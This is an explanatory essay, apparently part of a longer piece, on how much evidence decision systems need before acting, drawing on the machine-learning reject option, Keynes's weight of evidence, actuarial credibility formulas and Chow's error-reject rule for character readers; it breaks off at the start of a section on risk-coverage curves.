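# When an AI System Should Judge Its Evidence Too Thin to Act On

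## What makes evidence thin, and when thinness matters

Evidence is thin when there is too little of it, or when it is too unlike the case at hand, to support a decision. AI systems routinely face thin evidence because most of them generalise from past examples, which include many instances of some situations and very few of others. A typical system still returns an output for any input it receives, so somebody has to set a threshold of confidence or amount of evidence below which the system does not act on its own estimate.

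A courier company might use software to decide whether to promise next-day delivery for each order. The software has data on thousands of past deliveries to a street in a large city, but only three to a hill village. The village is a sparse input, a familiar kind of case with few past examples. An order from an island is an out-of-support input, one in a region where the training data has no examples, because the software learned only from mainland deliveries. An order for an address behind a customs post that opened last month is a novel input, because the post did not exist when the company built the software.

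Researchers do not always draw the lines there. In the long literature on the "reject option", which lets a model withhold a prediction, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) divides refusals into two types. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot recover the right answer from the features it has, perhaps because similar cases turn out differently. In novelty rejection, the input is too dissimilar to anything in training, whether because the training set was incomplete, a sensor broke, conditions changed or somebody built the input to mislead. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) applies the novelty label wherever there was "little or no training data", which covers both the village and the island. The two cases are worth keeping apart because they need different remedies. A few more deliveries to the village would help with the village, while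 a few thousand more on the mainland might not help with the island.

When an order is doubtful, the software can act and promise a delivery date, abstain and show no date, or defer by passing the order to a dispatcher. It can also use a fallback, such as the company's standard three-day promise. Insurers use a subtler fallback, which blends a short record with a group average. Or the company can gather more data first, by phoning the ferry office or tracking the next few parcels. Every option has a drawback. For example, a customer who sees no date may buy elsewhere, and the dispatcher has limited time.

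*GLiDE* (2026), a paper on calibrated decision models, distinguishes two sources of refusal. The user can apply a cut-off to the probabilities the model produces, or the model can learn in training to choose an "I don't know" option. The user can move the cut-off at will, but changing the learned option requires changing the model itself.

### Coverage, risk and calibration

Coverage is the share of cases on which the system acts, and selective risk is the error rate on those cases. Suppose the software assigns a confidence to each of 1,000 orders. At a threshold of 0.8, it makes 700 promises and breaks 70 of them, so coverage is 0.7 and selective risk is 0.1. At a threshold of 0.9, it makes 400 promises and breaks 16, so coverage drops to 0.4 and selective risk to 0.04. Both numbers depend on the population of orders. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which studies models whose inputs change over time,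 defines selective risk relative to a particular distribution of data, so a risk of 0.04 on mainland orders does not guarantee the same risk on island orders.

The trade works only if the system's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so nine in ten of the orders to which it assigns 0.9 arrive on time. But Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a predictor can be calibrated by giving the overall average for every input. If 85% of all orders arrive on time, software that outputs 0.85 for every address is perfectly calibrated, yet no threshold can separate its safe promises from its risky ones.

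### Chance, ignorance and the wrong kind of data

The same confidence figure can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance variation that remains however much data there is. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data or a better model would reduce. If accidents on the hill road delay one van in twenty, the uncertainty about whether a given van will be delayed is aleatoric. Uncertainty about whether the rate is one in twenty or one in five is epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, notes that measuring additional features can reduce the supposedly irreducible part, as live traffic reports would for the hill road. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, go further and treat the split as a modelling convention, since the same variability can carry either label depending on the model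 and the features.

A harder problem with "more data would reduce it" is that the effect depends on which data are added. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small counterexample. Inputs come in two types, 0 and 1, and every training example is type 0. A hidden fact, as likely to be true as false, determines the answer for type 1 inputs and doesn't affect type 0. The model therefore has one bit of uncertainty about a type 1 case. None of it is due to chance, because anyone who knew the hidden fact would know the answer. A million more type 0 examples would not reduce this uncertainty, but a single type 1 example would remove it.

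The island is in this position if the hidden fact is whether the ferry takes parcels, which a phone call would reveal but mainland deliveries never will. Young also shows that if a small share of ordinary data comes from the missing region, the uncertainty does shrink, but the amount of data needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. If one order in ten thousand goes to the island, the company learns almost nothing about it until it has handled about ten thousand orders. A user cannot tell from a single uncertainty score whether to collect more data or different data.

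### The balance of evidence and its weight

An estimate shows which way the evidence leans, but not how much evidence there is. John Maynard Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, called the amount of evidence the "weight" of an argument. New relevant evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight, because we then have "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". He illustrated this with two urns. One holds black and white balls in equal numbers, and the other holds them in an unknown proportion, with nothing to favour either colour. The chance of drawing white is one half for both urns, but that estimate has more weight for the urn with the known contents.

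Keynes held that when two conclusions are equally probable, the one with more weight of evidence behind it is no more likely to be right. More weight often comes with a narrower margin of error, but it doesn't have to, because evidence that rules out the middle of a range adds knowledge and can widen the spread. We can only sometimes tell which of two bodies of evidence has more weight. The clear case is when one contains everything in the other and something more.

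Keynes could not settle whether weight should affect action, that is, whether one should prefer the option with more knowledge behind it when two probabilities are equal. He called the question "highly perplexing". He leaned towards yes and wrote down a coefficient that would mark down a prospect for low weight and high risk, but he doubted that any such formula was the answer. He also saw no principle for deciding when to stop gathering information. He kept the distinction between weight and probability in *The General Theory*, where he explains in a footnote that by "very uncertain" he does not mean "very improbable". *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) takes that footnote as its starting point.

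### Two systems that both estimate 0.6

We can answer much of Keynes's question with an example. Two courier systems must each decide whether to promise next-day delivery to a village. A kept promise scores 1, a broken one scores -1, and declining scores 0. Both systems estimate the chance of success at 0.6.

A Beta distribution is a standard way to express belief about an unknown success rate. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b), and each new success adds 1 to a, while each failure adds 1 to b. Both systems start from Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate as equally likely. The short-record system has seen two successes and one failure, so its belief is Beta(3, 2). The long-record system has seen 299 successes and 199 failures, so its belief is Beta(300, 200). Loosely, the mean corresponds to what Keynes called the balance of evidence, and a + b corresponds to its weight.

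The weight of the evidence doesn't affect whether to make a single promise now. Promising has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 for each system, compared with 0 for not promising, so both should promise. The short-record system faces a 31% chance that the village's true rate is below one half, which would make the promise a bad bet. But the 0.2 already accounts for that chance and for the offsetting chance that the true rate is well above 0.6. If a rule lowered the short-record estimate to 0.45 because the evidence was thin, the system would turn down a bet worth 0.2.

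This assumes the aim is the best average result. A company that judged each option by the lowest success rate in its 95% range would refuse on the short record, where the range runs from about 0.19 to 0.93, and accept on the long one, where it runs from about 0.56 to 0.64. That policy is coherent, but it accepts a lower average result in exchange for caution, and whoever adopts it should be able to explain why that trade is worthwhile.

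Suppose each system can watch two parcels travel to the village before it decides, free of charge and with no commitment. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an offer like this can never lower expected value, and Torsell (2024) sets out the proof step by step in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Without the observation, the decision maker has to pick one act for all the possible results, so it adds up each act's value over those results and takes the act with the highest total. With the observation, it can pick the best act for each result, and the total is the sum of those best values. The second total is at least as large as the first, because the decision maker can still pick the same act for every result. It is strictly larger unless a single act is best whatever the result.

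For the short-record system the two parcels can turn out as follows.

| Result | Probability | New belief | Value of promising | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on time | 2/5 | Beta(5, 2) | 3/7 | Promise |
| One on time, one late | 2/5 | Beta(4, 3) | 1/7 | Promise |
| Both late | 1/5 | Beta(3, 4) | −1/7 | Decline |

Two late parcels would make the short-record system decline to promise, avoiding an expected loss of 1/7. That happens one time in five, so the trial is worth 1/5 × 1/7 = 1/35, or about 0.03. The long-record system gains nothing from the trial, because two late parcels would move its estimate only from 0.600 to 0.598 and it would still promise. It would take more than a hundred late parcels in a row to change its decision.

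The same arithmetic partly supplies the stopping rule that Keynes could not find. Even perfect knowledge of the village's rate would be worth only 0.0875 to the short-record system for this one promise, so no investigation that costs more than that is worthwhile. But one trial parcel alone is worth nothing here, because even a late one would only bring the estimate to exactly 0.5, where promising and declining tie. A company that considered only the value of the next observation would therefore stop at once and miss the gain from two.

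Good's result holds only if the observation is free and does not alter the thing observed, and if the decision maker updates by the rules of probability and then maximises expected value. Bayesians commonly hold that in any supposed exception, learning only appears to be free, a view that Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, labels "lore". In a working system, it is usually obvious that learning is not free, for example because a customer is waiting.

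### When thinness should change what a system does

So only the estimate matters when a system makes a single bet with fixed stakes, has a trustworthy model, and has no chance to learn more. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, the amount of evidence matters too.

Thinness matters most clearly when the system can wait or ask. In the example, that chance is worth only 1/35 because the decision concerns one parcel. If the company were instead setting its policy for the next 1,000 orders from the village, expected earnings would be 200 in total under either system. But all 1,000 orders share one unknown success rate, so an error in the estimate would affect every order. The short-record system has roughly a 31% chance of ending with a net loss, against about one in ten thousand for the long-record system. A company that cared only about the average and could never revise its policy might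 still be indifferent between them, but few companies are like that, and the two free trials would now be worth about 29 instead of 0.03. Orders from a thousand different villages, each with its own short record and its own rate, would be far less risky because the overestimates and underestimates would largely cancel. In 1931, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson used repeated bets to explain why people prefer probabilities that rest on more data, and Torsell counts her argument as a forerunner of Good's.

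Doubt about the model is harder to deal with, because every number in the example came from the model, including the value of looking further. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) defines uncertainty as the loss a decision maker expects from the best available action, and the value of new data as the expected fall in that loss. In practice, the system has to estimate that fall by simulating the unseen data with its own model. If the model is wrong, its estimate of the value of new data may be wrong too.

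We should therefore distinguish two kinds of thin evidence. Evidence about a case is thin when there are few relevant records for it, and a sound model will show this through a wide distribution such as Beta(3, 2). There can also be thin evidence about the model, meaning few checks on whether its assumptions hold where the system is now working, and the model's output may not show this. Beta(300, 200) is narrow because the model treats all 498 past deliveries as the same kind of event as the next one. It would be just as narrow if all of those deliveries took place in summer and the next one were in January.

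A classifier's confidence score often cannot show that an input is unlike the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that many common classifiers learn only how features relate to answers and keep no record of which inputs were common in training. For example, Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image models on satellite scenes with simulated cloud. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 0.15, yet confidence stayed so high that a rule of abstaining below a threshold accepted nearly every prediction. One attempted repair roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

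A popular alternative is to ask several models and measure how much they disagree. Young tested this on a noisy version of the two-type puzzle, where the true epistemic uncertainty is fixed at 0.368 nats (a unit of information). As training went on, disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035. The networks had converged on the same hedged answer, and their agreement gave no information about the missing data.

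Evidence about a model has to come from outside it. Bickford Smith and colleagues likewise conclude that uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign of whether to trust a model, and that somebody has to compare its predictions with what actually happened. Those checks can also be thin. A model that was wrong 14% of the time would still predict twenty January deliveries without an error about one time in twenty.

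## Accident rates: how insurers weigh a short record

Insurers had a numerical rule for thin evidence decades before they had computers. It came from workers' compensation insurance, which pays for injuries at work. An insurer charges each employer a rate per hundred dollars of payroll that depends on the kind of work. In 1914, several American states had only recently passed compensation laws, so insurers had short records of claim costs. The actuary Albert Mowbray asked in *How Extensive a Payroll Exposure Is Necessary* how much payroll an insurer has to observe before it can rely on the cost it calculates.

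He called a calculated cost dependable if there is a high probability that it lies within a chosen margin of the true cost. He expected insurers to choose the probability and the margin based on factors such as their financial reserves. He considered only chance variation. A record can also mislead because the law has changed or because it covers an unusual mix of employers, but he thought the mathematics of chance had to come first.

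His example used a hypothetical table in which 5.52% of workers suffer a temporary disability in a year and 0.06% die in an accident. To have a 90% probability of landing within 10% of the true rate, an insurer has to observe 4,605 workers for disability and 448,264 for death. At average wages of $600 a year, those groups have payrolls of about $2.8 million and $270 million. The insurer needs roughly the same number of events in each case, about 254 disabilities or 269 deaths, but deaths are rarer, so it has to observe more workers to see enough of them.

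Mowbray also noted that an insurer needs far fewer than 448,264 workers, because it has to estimate the total cost of accidents, not the death rate. Deaths made up about a sixth of the total cost in his figures, so a 60% error in the cost of deaths changes the total by only 10%. A group of 12,452 workers is enough to keep the error in the cost of deaths within 60%. He added that an insurer would really need considerably more, since the cost of other accidents varies too.

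He ended by warning that a rate stays dependable only while conditions stay the same. If a later record falls outside the margin, the insurer should look for a change, such as workers becoming more willing to file claims. He also warned that the method does not cover catastrophes, because his formula treats accidents as independent events and so gives almost no probability to a disaster that kills a hundred people at once. He therefore ruled it out for industries such as coal mining and blasting unless it was greatly modified.

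### A standard of 1,082 claims

Later actuaries counted claims instead of workers, which makes the arithmetic simpler. Suppose an insurer expects n claims, and claims arrive independently at a steady rate. The actual number then follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is √n. As a share of the expected number, the standard deviation is √n/n, or 1/√n. When n is large, about 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the expected number. So if the insurer wants 90% of outcomes to lie within 5%, it needs

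1.645/√n = 0.05, which gives n = (1.645/0.05)² ≈ 1,082.

With a 10% margin the answer is 271, which matches Mowbray's 269 deaths apart from rounding. By 1962, when Longley-Cook wrote *An Introduction to Credibility Theory* for actuarial students, 1,082 was widely accepted. Actuaries call such a figure the full credibility standard, the amount of data at which an insurer relies on a record alone.

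The figure of 1,082 covers only how often claims occur. Claims also differ in size, so their total cost is harder to estimate than their number. In the textbook chapter *Credibility*, Mahler and Dean (2001) work through an example in which claims average $2,000 with a standard deviation of $4,000. Estimating total cost with the same precision then takes 5,410 claims, five times as many. Longley-Cook knew this but still defended using 1,082 for costs. He argued that the probability and the margin were arbitrary to begin with, so an insurer can keep the count and treat it as a looser standard. In the textbook example, 1,082 claims give a 90% chance that the estimate is within about 11% of the true cost, instead of 5%.

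Most records fall short of the standard. The insurer then blends the employer's record with a fallback, usually the average rate for employers of the same kind:

estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × fallback

Z is the credibility weight, a number between 0 and 1. Under the square-root rule, Z is the square root of n/1,082, up to a maximum of 1. A short record varies more than a long one, so the insurer can compensate by giving it less weight. A record a quarter as long as the standard has twice the standard deviation. A weight of one half reduces the variation it adds to the price to the level the insurer already accepts from a full record.

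The rule only limits how far luck can move the price. It doesn't account for how much employers really differ from each other or how good the fallback is. Longley-Cook quotes an earlier actuary, Francis Perryman, who traced the rule to the way astronomers and engineers combine observations and doubted that their principles suited insurance.

### Weighing an employer against its class

In *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918), the actuary Albert Whitney described an employer that is clearly a machine shop. If the insurer knew nothing else, it should charge the shop the average rate for machine shops. But the shop has its own accident record, which usually differs from the average. The insurer has to judge how much of the difference is luck and how much reflects a safer or more dangerous shop.

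The answer depends on the class as well as on the shop. A bad record is probably bad luck if machine shops are all much alike, but it more likely reflects a bad shop if they differ widely. Whitney derived a short formula in which the weight on an employer's record is the number of claims expected from that employer, divided by that number plus a constant K. He said that insurers would have to set K by judgment, and he and his colleagues chose between versions of the theory partly by whether the resulting rates looked sensible to underwriters.

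Whitney's formula has no point at which an employer's record starts or stops counting, and he saw this as an advantage. He kept only one cut-off, a minimum size below which working out an individual rate would cost more than it was worth.

In *Experience Rating and Credibility*, a paper for a 1966 colloquium, the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann put the problem in its modern form. An insurer holds a mixed portfolio of risks, each with its own correct premium that nobody can observe. The insurer aims to minimize the squared gap between the premium it charges and the correct premium, on average over the portfolio. It does not aim to match each customer's premium to that customer's claims, because then everybody would just pay for their own accidents. As a practical approximation, Bühlmann considered only weighted averages of the customer's record and the portfolio average.

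That approach leads to the formula which now carries his name, Z = n/(n + k). It has the same shape as Whitney's, but k has a definite meaning. Mahler (1986), in *An Actuarial Note on Credibility Parameters*, gives the derivation. A blended estimate can go wrong in two ways:

- The employer's own record contains luck. If the variance of the record around the employer's true rate is W, this contributes Z² × W to the expected squared error.
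- The employer differs from its class. If the variance of true rates between employers is B, this contributes (1 − Z)² × B.

The sum is smallest when Z = B/(B + W). The luck in a record averages out as the record grows, so W is a constant w divided by n. Substituting w/n for W gives Z = n/(n + k), where k = w/B, the variation within a risk divided by the variation between risks. The insurer therefore gives more weight to the class average when records are noisy, which makes k large, and more to the employer's own record when the real differences between employers are large, which makes k small.

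For claim counts, if each employer's rate is expressed as a multiple of the class rate, w is about 1, so k is about one divided by the variance between employers. A k of 135 means that true accident rates within the class have a standard deviation of about 9% of the class average. In 1970, Bühlmann and Erwin Straub published a later version of the formula that replaces the number of observations with a measure of exposure, such as premium or vehicle-years, so that years with more exposure count for more.

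### One employer under both rules

Suppose the class rate predicts 300 claims for an employer that has had 390, or 30% more. Under the square-root rule, Z is √(300/1,082), or about 0.53, so the employer pays a surcharge of 0.53 × 30%, or about 16%. Under Bühlmann's formula with k = 135, Z is 300/435, or about 0.69, and the surcharge is about 21%. On a class premium of $100,000, the two bills differ by about $5,000.

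Chance alone would almost never produce 90 extra claims, because the standard deviation of a count of 300 is about 17. But an employer that is really 30% worse would also be very unusual in a class whose true rates have a standard deviation of only 9%. More likely, the employer is worse than average and also had some bad luck, so the formula raises the premium only for the part of the excess that is likely to last.

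The next table applies both rules to employers of different sizes, all with records 30% worse than the class rate predicts.

| Claims expected | Z, square-root rule | Surcharge | Z, Bühlmann with k = 135 | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 3% | 0.07 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 9% | 0.43 | 13% |
| 300 | 0.53 | 16% | 0.69 | 21% |
| 1,082 | 1.00 | 30% | 0.89 | 27% |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 30% | 0.97 | 29% |

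An insurer using the square-root rule gives full weight to a record of 1,082 or more claims and no weight to the class average. Bühlmann's formula always gives the class average at least a little weight, because that average always contains some information about the members of the class.

The top row shows a drawback of the fallback. A small employer with a record 30% better than its class gets only 2% or 3% off, however careful it has been. Whitney wrote that for small employers, only schedule rating produced substantial differences in price. Under schedule rating, the insurer inspects the premises and adjusts the rate for their physical condition, so an employer that repaired its plant would benefit at once, without waiting years for a longer claims record.

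Mahler found that the two rules roughly agree when the full standard is eight times k, which is where the 135 in the example comes from. Even then, their values of Z can differ by up to 0.17, and an employer with 300 expected claims is close to the worst case. He suggests using the conversion when an insurer prefers Bühlmann's method but may have to file its rates in a state where the insurance department accepts only the older one. If the insurer's k is 2,500 car-years and it expects 5 claims per 100 car-years, then k is 125 claims and the matching full standard is about 1,000 claims.

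He also asked what happens if the insurer gets k wrong. Using double or half the correct k shifts Z by at most 17 percentage points and raises the expected squared error of the estimate by at most 13%. For the employer above, doubling k to 270 lowers the surcharge from 21% to 16%, the same as under the square-root rule, and halving k raises the surcharge to 24%.

This tolerance arises because the error curve is flat near its lowest point. If the true k is 135, charging every employer of this size the class rate gives a root-mean-square error of about 8.6% of the class rate. Relying entirely on each employer's own record reduces the error to 5.8%, the square-root blend to 5.1%, and Bühlmann's blend to 4.8%. So the choice between the two blends affects the error much less than the decision to use the employer's record at all.

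### Where the method is weak

The most obvious objection to the 1,082-claim standard is that it depends on a 90% probability and a 5% margin, and no fact about accidents dictates either. With a 10% margin, the standard is 271 claims, so the employer in the example would be rated entirely on its own record and pay the full 30% surcharge. In Longley-Cook's table, a 99% probability and a 2.5% margin require 10,623 claims, so the same employer would pay a 5% surcharge.

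Mahler and Dean concede that the method involves "somewhat arbitrary judgments", some of which actuaries may have made decades ago, but reply that it has been useful. Longley-Cook has a better defence. He says the standard is meant to make insurers treat large and small records consistently, and that a very demanding one would make premiums slower to respond when accident conditions change. These are reasons to have a standard and not to set it too high, but they don't justify 1,082 in particular. Bühlmann's k is easier to defend, because it comes from variation the insurer can measure and minimises an error the insurer can state. However, the insurer needs records from many risks to estimate k.

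A harder problem is that a count of claims cannot show whether the underlying risk has changed. If a factory replaced its old presses last year, the 1,082 claims from before then still give its record full credibility. Mowbray's first warning was about this problem, which also arises when the courier's summer deliveries are used to judge its January promise.

In ten years of commercial motor insurance results from 96 US insurers, the records of the largest insurers, which had the most data, went out of date fastest. Morris (2026), in *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay*, used these results to test the Bühlmann–Straub formula, treating each insurer as one account and holding back the last two years to check the predictions. The rank correlation between an insurer's results in two years, relative to the market, fell only from 0.45 for adjacent years to 0.40 for years three apart among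 the smallest third of insurers, but from 0.51 to 0.18 among the largest third. The formula gave a typical large account a weight of 0.93 on its own record, counting old premium the same as new.

In the same test, Morris found an error in k much larger than the twofold error Mahler's reassurance applies to. When he estimated k separately by size, he got about 577 for small insurers and 51,360 for large ones (in units of premium), compared with 17,547 for the whole portfolio. The pooled k was therefore about thirty times too high for small insurers, judged by their own group's estimate. It gave a typical small account a weight of 0.16, where the group's own k would have given 0.85. In the held-back years, the real differences between small accounts were about four times as large as the formula predicted.

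The fallback may also not resemble the case being judged. In Morris's data, large insurers dominated the portfolio average because it weights each insurer by its premium. Small and mid-sized insurers mostly had better results than that average, so pulling their estimates towards it would overstate the average cost by about 6% for the small group and 26% for the mid-sized group. A low credibility weight, often described as the cautious choice, would have moved their prices towards the wrong figure.

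The class rate that insurers fall back on can also rest on thin evidence. Whitney said the balance should depend partly on how reliable the class rate is, but he left this out of his final formula for simplicity. Longley-Cook points out that when the new data for a class are scarce, the old data behind its existing rate are usually scarce too. Giving the new data little weight then means relying on the old rate more than its data justify. He thought the system worked in practice mainly because insurers rarely set a rate in isolation, and each rate has to fit a pattern with many others.

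Morris proposes a model that jointly estimates the weight, the fallback and the rate at which old years lose influence. It reduced prediction error by 25% compared with the standard formula, with a 90% interval from 7% to 42%. A version of Bühlmann–Straub that he repaired one assumption at a time came within about 2.5% of the new model overall, though it did worse on small accounts. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from dropping the bad assumptions, whichever model is used. The accounts here are whole insurance companies, so the figures may not apply to machine shops.

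### The profession's reply

American actuaries answer these objections with a code of practice, the Actuarial Standards Board's Actuarial Standard of Practice 25, *Credibility Procedures* (2013). Under this standard, actuaries should blend a record only with experience that has similar characteristics, such as the type of coverage and the frequency and severity of claims. They should not use dissimilar data unless an adjustment can make them similar. They should also consider whether recent experience predicts better than older experience, and whether parts of a dataset are unlike the rest.

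The standard deals with the right problems but leaves nearly all the decisions to the actuary. It sets no probability, margin or minimum count, and includes no test of similarity. Where no similar experience exists, the actuary should use professional judgment. An actuary may assign full, partial or no credibility without a rigorous mathematical model. The actuary should also disclose the procedure and any material change to it, but only where the actuary judges disclosure appropriate. The protection comes from a professional who must be able to defend the choice, and an automated pricing system has no such person unless its owner appoints one.

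### Credibility inside machine learning

Insurers sort customers in several ways at once, which makes every group smaller. Longley-Cook gives the example of three classifications with five levels each, which produce 125 groups, none with enough claims to give a reliable rate on its own. He compares the data to a cake that can be sliced in any one direction but crumbles if sliced in several at once. Actuaries dealt with this by assuming, for example, that moving from one territory to another changes every rate by the same proportion. They could then estimate that proportion by pooling all the customers in each territory.

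Regression models now estimate all those proportions together. However, Holmes and Casotto (2024) point out in *Penalized Regression and Lasso Credibility* that an ordinary generalised linear model, the usual tool for pricing, gives full credibility to every group's data, whatever the group's size. Holmes (2025) illustrated this with workers' compensation in *Comparison of Penalized Modeling Techniques*, a talk for US insurance regulators. If a job class has only a few workers, the model reproduces whatever happened to them. It may report a wide margin of uncertainty, but it does not move the price towards the average.

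Holmes and Casotto's remedy is the lasso, a form of penalised regression. It adds a penalty to the model's error for each departure from a default, in proportion to the size of the departure. If a class has only a handful of claims, fitting them closely reduces the error by less than the penalty adds, so the class stays at the default. A class with thousands of claims moves most of the way to its own record. Unlike Bühlmann's formula, the lasso has a threshold of strength below which evidence has no effect on the price. Holmes, who works for Akur8, a company that sells pricing software to insurers, reports in an article on the method that a lasso credibility model fitted to a small dataset outperformed the countrywide model.

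Hierarchical models, or mixed-effects models, are closer to Bühlmann's method. They treat the groups as draws from a common distribution and pull each group's estimate towards the overall mean by an amount that depends on how much data the group has. In the simplest case, as Morris notes, the pull is approximately the Bühlmann–Straub weight. An insurer can also train a model on pooled data from the whole market and then continue training it on data from its own customers. The market model serves as the class rate, and the insurer's own data move the predictions away from it.

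Some researchers have built the credibility formula into a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. During training, their Credibility Transformer randomly swaps its summary of an individual policy for a summary of the whole portfolio, so it learns to predict from both. *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (Padayachy, Richman and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to retrieve similar policies and their claims before it predicts claims for a policy. The model multiplies the information about each retrieved policy's claims by Bühlmann's weight, v/(v + κ), where v is how long that policy was in force and κ is a constant.

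The model was trained on 610,206 policies from a public dataset of French motor insurance and tested on another 67,801. It was scored by Poisson deviance, a standard error measure for claim counts, where lower is better.

| Model | Error on test policies |
|---|---|
| Same rate for everyone | 25.445 |
| Ordinary regression | 24.102 |
| Plain neural network | 23.819 |
| Original Credibility Transformer | 23.788 |
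| With similar policies added, fully tuned | 23.710 |

The last three figures are averages over five training runs. The new model was the best of these, but ordinary regression achieved about 77% of its improvement over a flat rate, and the plain network about 94%. When Padayachy and colleagues averaged the predictions of the five runs, the error fell to 23.676. A rival network without the retrieval step had an error of 23.667 when averaged the same way. So building in credibility helps a little on a dataset this large.

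The researchers tested whether adding similar policies helps more where data are missing. They removed the 11 French regions with the least data from the training set and relabelled them all "unseen". They gave the same label to six regions that stayed in training, so the model could learn a general response to it. On the removed regions, a flat rate had an error of 21.091, the Credibility Transformer had an error of 20.282, and adding similar policies reduced that to 20.259. Adding similar policies therefore accounted for about 3% of the total improvement.

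The test was also fairly easy, because the removed regions resembled those used for training. They had between 5 and 9 claims per 100 years of cover, against 6 to 9 in the training regions, and the model still had each driver's age, car and claims history. Each removed region was therefore outside the training data on one feature and ordinary on the rest. The result is good evidence that the model can price a new French region, but much weaker evidence that it can price a new kind of vehicle that crashes in unfamiliar ways, even though Padayachy and colleagues give new vehicle models as a reason for the work.

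### A formula that always returns a number

All 76,226 policies from the removed regions got a price. A credibility formula also gives a price to an employer with no record. If the employer opened yesterday, n is 0, so Z is 0 and the formula returns the class average. The employer gets a price in dollars, just as one with 5,000 past claims would, and the price alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on.

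An insurer uses the number of claims to decide how far to trust an employer's record. An employer with fewer than 1,082 claims still gets insured, but its own record has less influence on its premium. This differs from a rule that withholds a medical treatment until enough patients have had it, which uses a count to decide whether to act at all. It also differs from abstaining when an error would do too much harm.

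Insurers have good reasons for working this way, because a company that offers cover has to set a price, and it sets thousands of them. Arthur Bailey, an actuary whom Longley-Cook quotes, observed that such a company does not need every estimate to be unbiased, as long as a group of them is right in total. An overcharge in one place can offset an undercharge in another. Bühlmann claimed more broadly, from the experience of the trade, that actuaries had always had to price unusual risks on little data, and that their decisions were more successful when they stated a subjective judgment than when they chose to "abstain from any judgment".

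That argument is sound for a large book of separate, moderate risks. It fails for the coal mine, where one explosion can cost more than years of premiums and the other policies may not absorb the loss. Insurers deal with such losses outside the formula. Whitney's committee excluded the part of a catastrophic loss above a certain size from the employer's record, and Mahler and Dean describe capping large losses as common practice. An underwriter can also refuse cover, but a person has to decide that, because no value of Z between 0 and 1 represents a refusal.

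## Image and character recognition: a classifier that may decline to answer

A machine that reads bank documents can hand a doubtful one to a clerk. *A pattern identification system using linear decision functions* (Griffin, King and Tunis, 1963) describes how ERMA, an early reader for characters printed in magnetic ink, told apart ten digits and four special symbols. The machine sampled the electrical signal from each character at several moments and compared the samples with those from a perfect specimen of each symbol. It named a symbol only if that symbol matched better than every other by a set factor. Otherwise it reported that it could not identify the character.

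Requiring a bigger lead reduced misreadings but increased rejections, and the engineers had no principle for choosing how big the lead should be. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, supplied one in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957). Chow treated each reading as a decision, assigned losses to the possible outcomes, and looked for the rule with the lowest expected loss.

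### What an error costs and what a rejection costs

Suppose a correct reading costs nothing, an error costs e and a rejection costs r. If the most likely symbol has probability p, naming it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × e. Rejecting the character costs r whatever it is. So the machine should reject when

(1 − p) × e > r, which means p < 1 − r/e.

Suppose a smudged digit is a 4 with probability 0.93 and a 9 with probability 0.07. If an error has a loss of 10 and a rejection has a loss of 1, the threshold is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Calling the digit a 4 has an expected loss of 0.7, which is less than 1, so the machine should do it. If an error has a loss of 100, the threshold rises to 0.99, even though the evidence about the digit is the same. Calling it a 4 now has an expected loss of 7, so the machine should pass it to the clerk.

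Only the ratio of the penalty for a rejection to the penalty for an error matters. If that ratio is high enough, the machine should never reject. With ten possible digits, the most likely one always has a probability of at least 0.1, so the machine should always guess if the penalty for a rejection is more than 90% of the penalty for an error.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold a probability falls on. If the threshold is 0.8, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

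*Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) derives an inequality showing that the costs also limit how much the machine can reject. Every rejected character has a chance of error above r/e. Suppose the machine would misread 2% of characters if it had to name them all. With r/e at 0.1, it can reject at most 20% of them, because 20% of characters with a one-in-ten chance of error would already account for the whole 2%. With r/e at 0.01, the same calculation gives 200%, which sets no limit, so a bank this concerned about errors might have to employ many clerks.

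*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) shows that the error rate can be calculated directly from the rejection rate. For example, suppose that raising the confidence threshold from 0.90 to 0.91 makes the machine reject 20 more characters out of 1,000. Each had a 9% to 10% chance of being misread, so the machine avoids about two errors. Adding up such steps gives the error rate at any threshold without checking any readings. The calculation relies on the machine's own probabilities, so it will underestimate the error rate if the machine is overconfident.

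*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class. If a bank's digit reader is too confident about 7s, for example, the bank can raise the threshold for 7s only.

The costs can be wrong too. Griffin and colleagues note that a fixed cost per character is not always realistic, and that successive characters may depend on each other. Some account numbers include a check digit that exposes a misreading elsewhere in the number. A misreading that the check catches does less harm than one that sends money to the wrong account.

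### The risk-coverage curve

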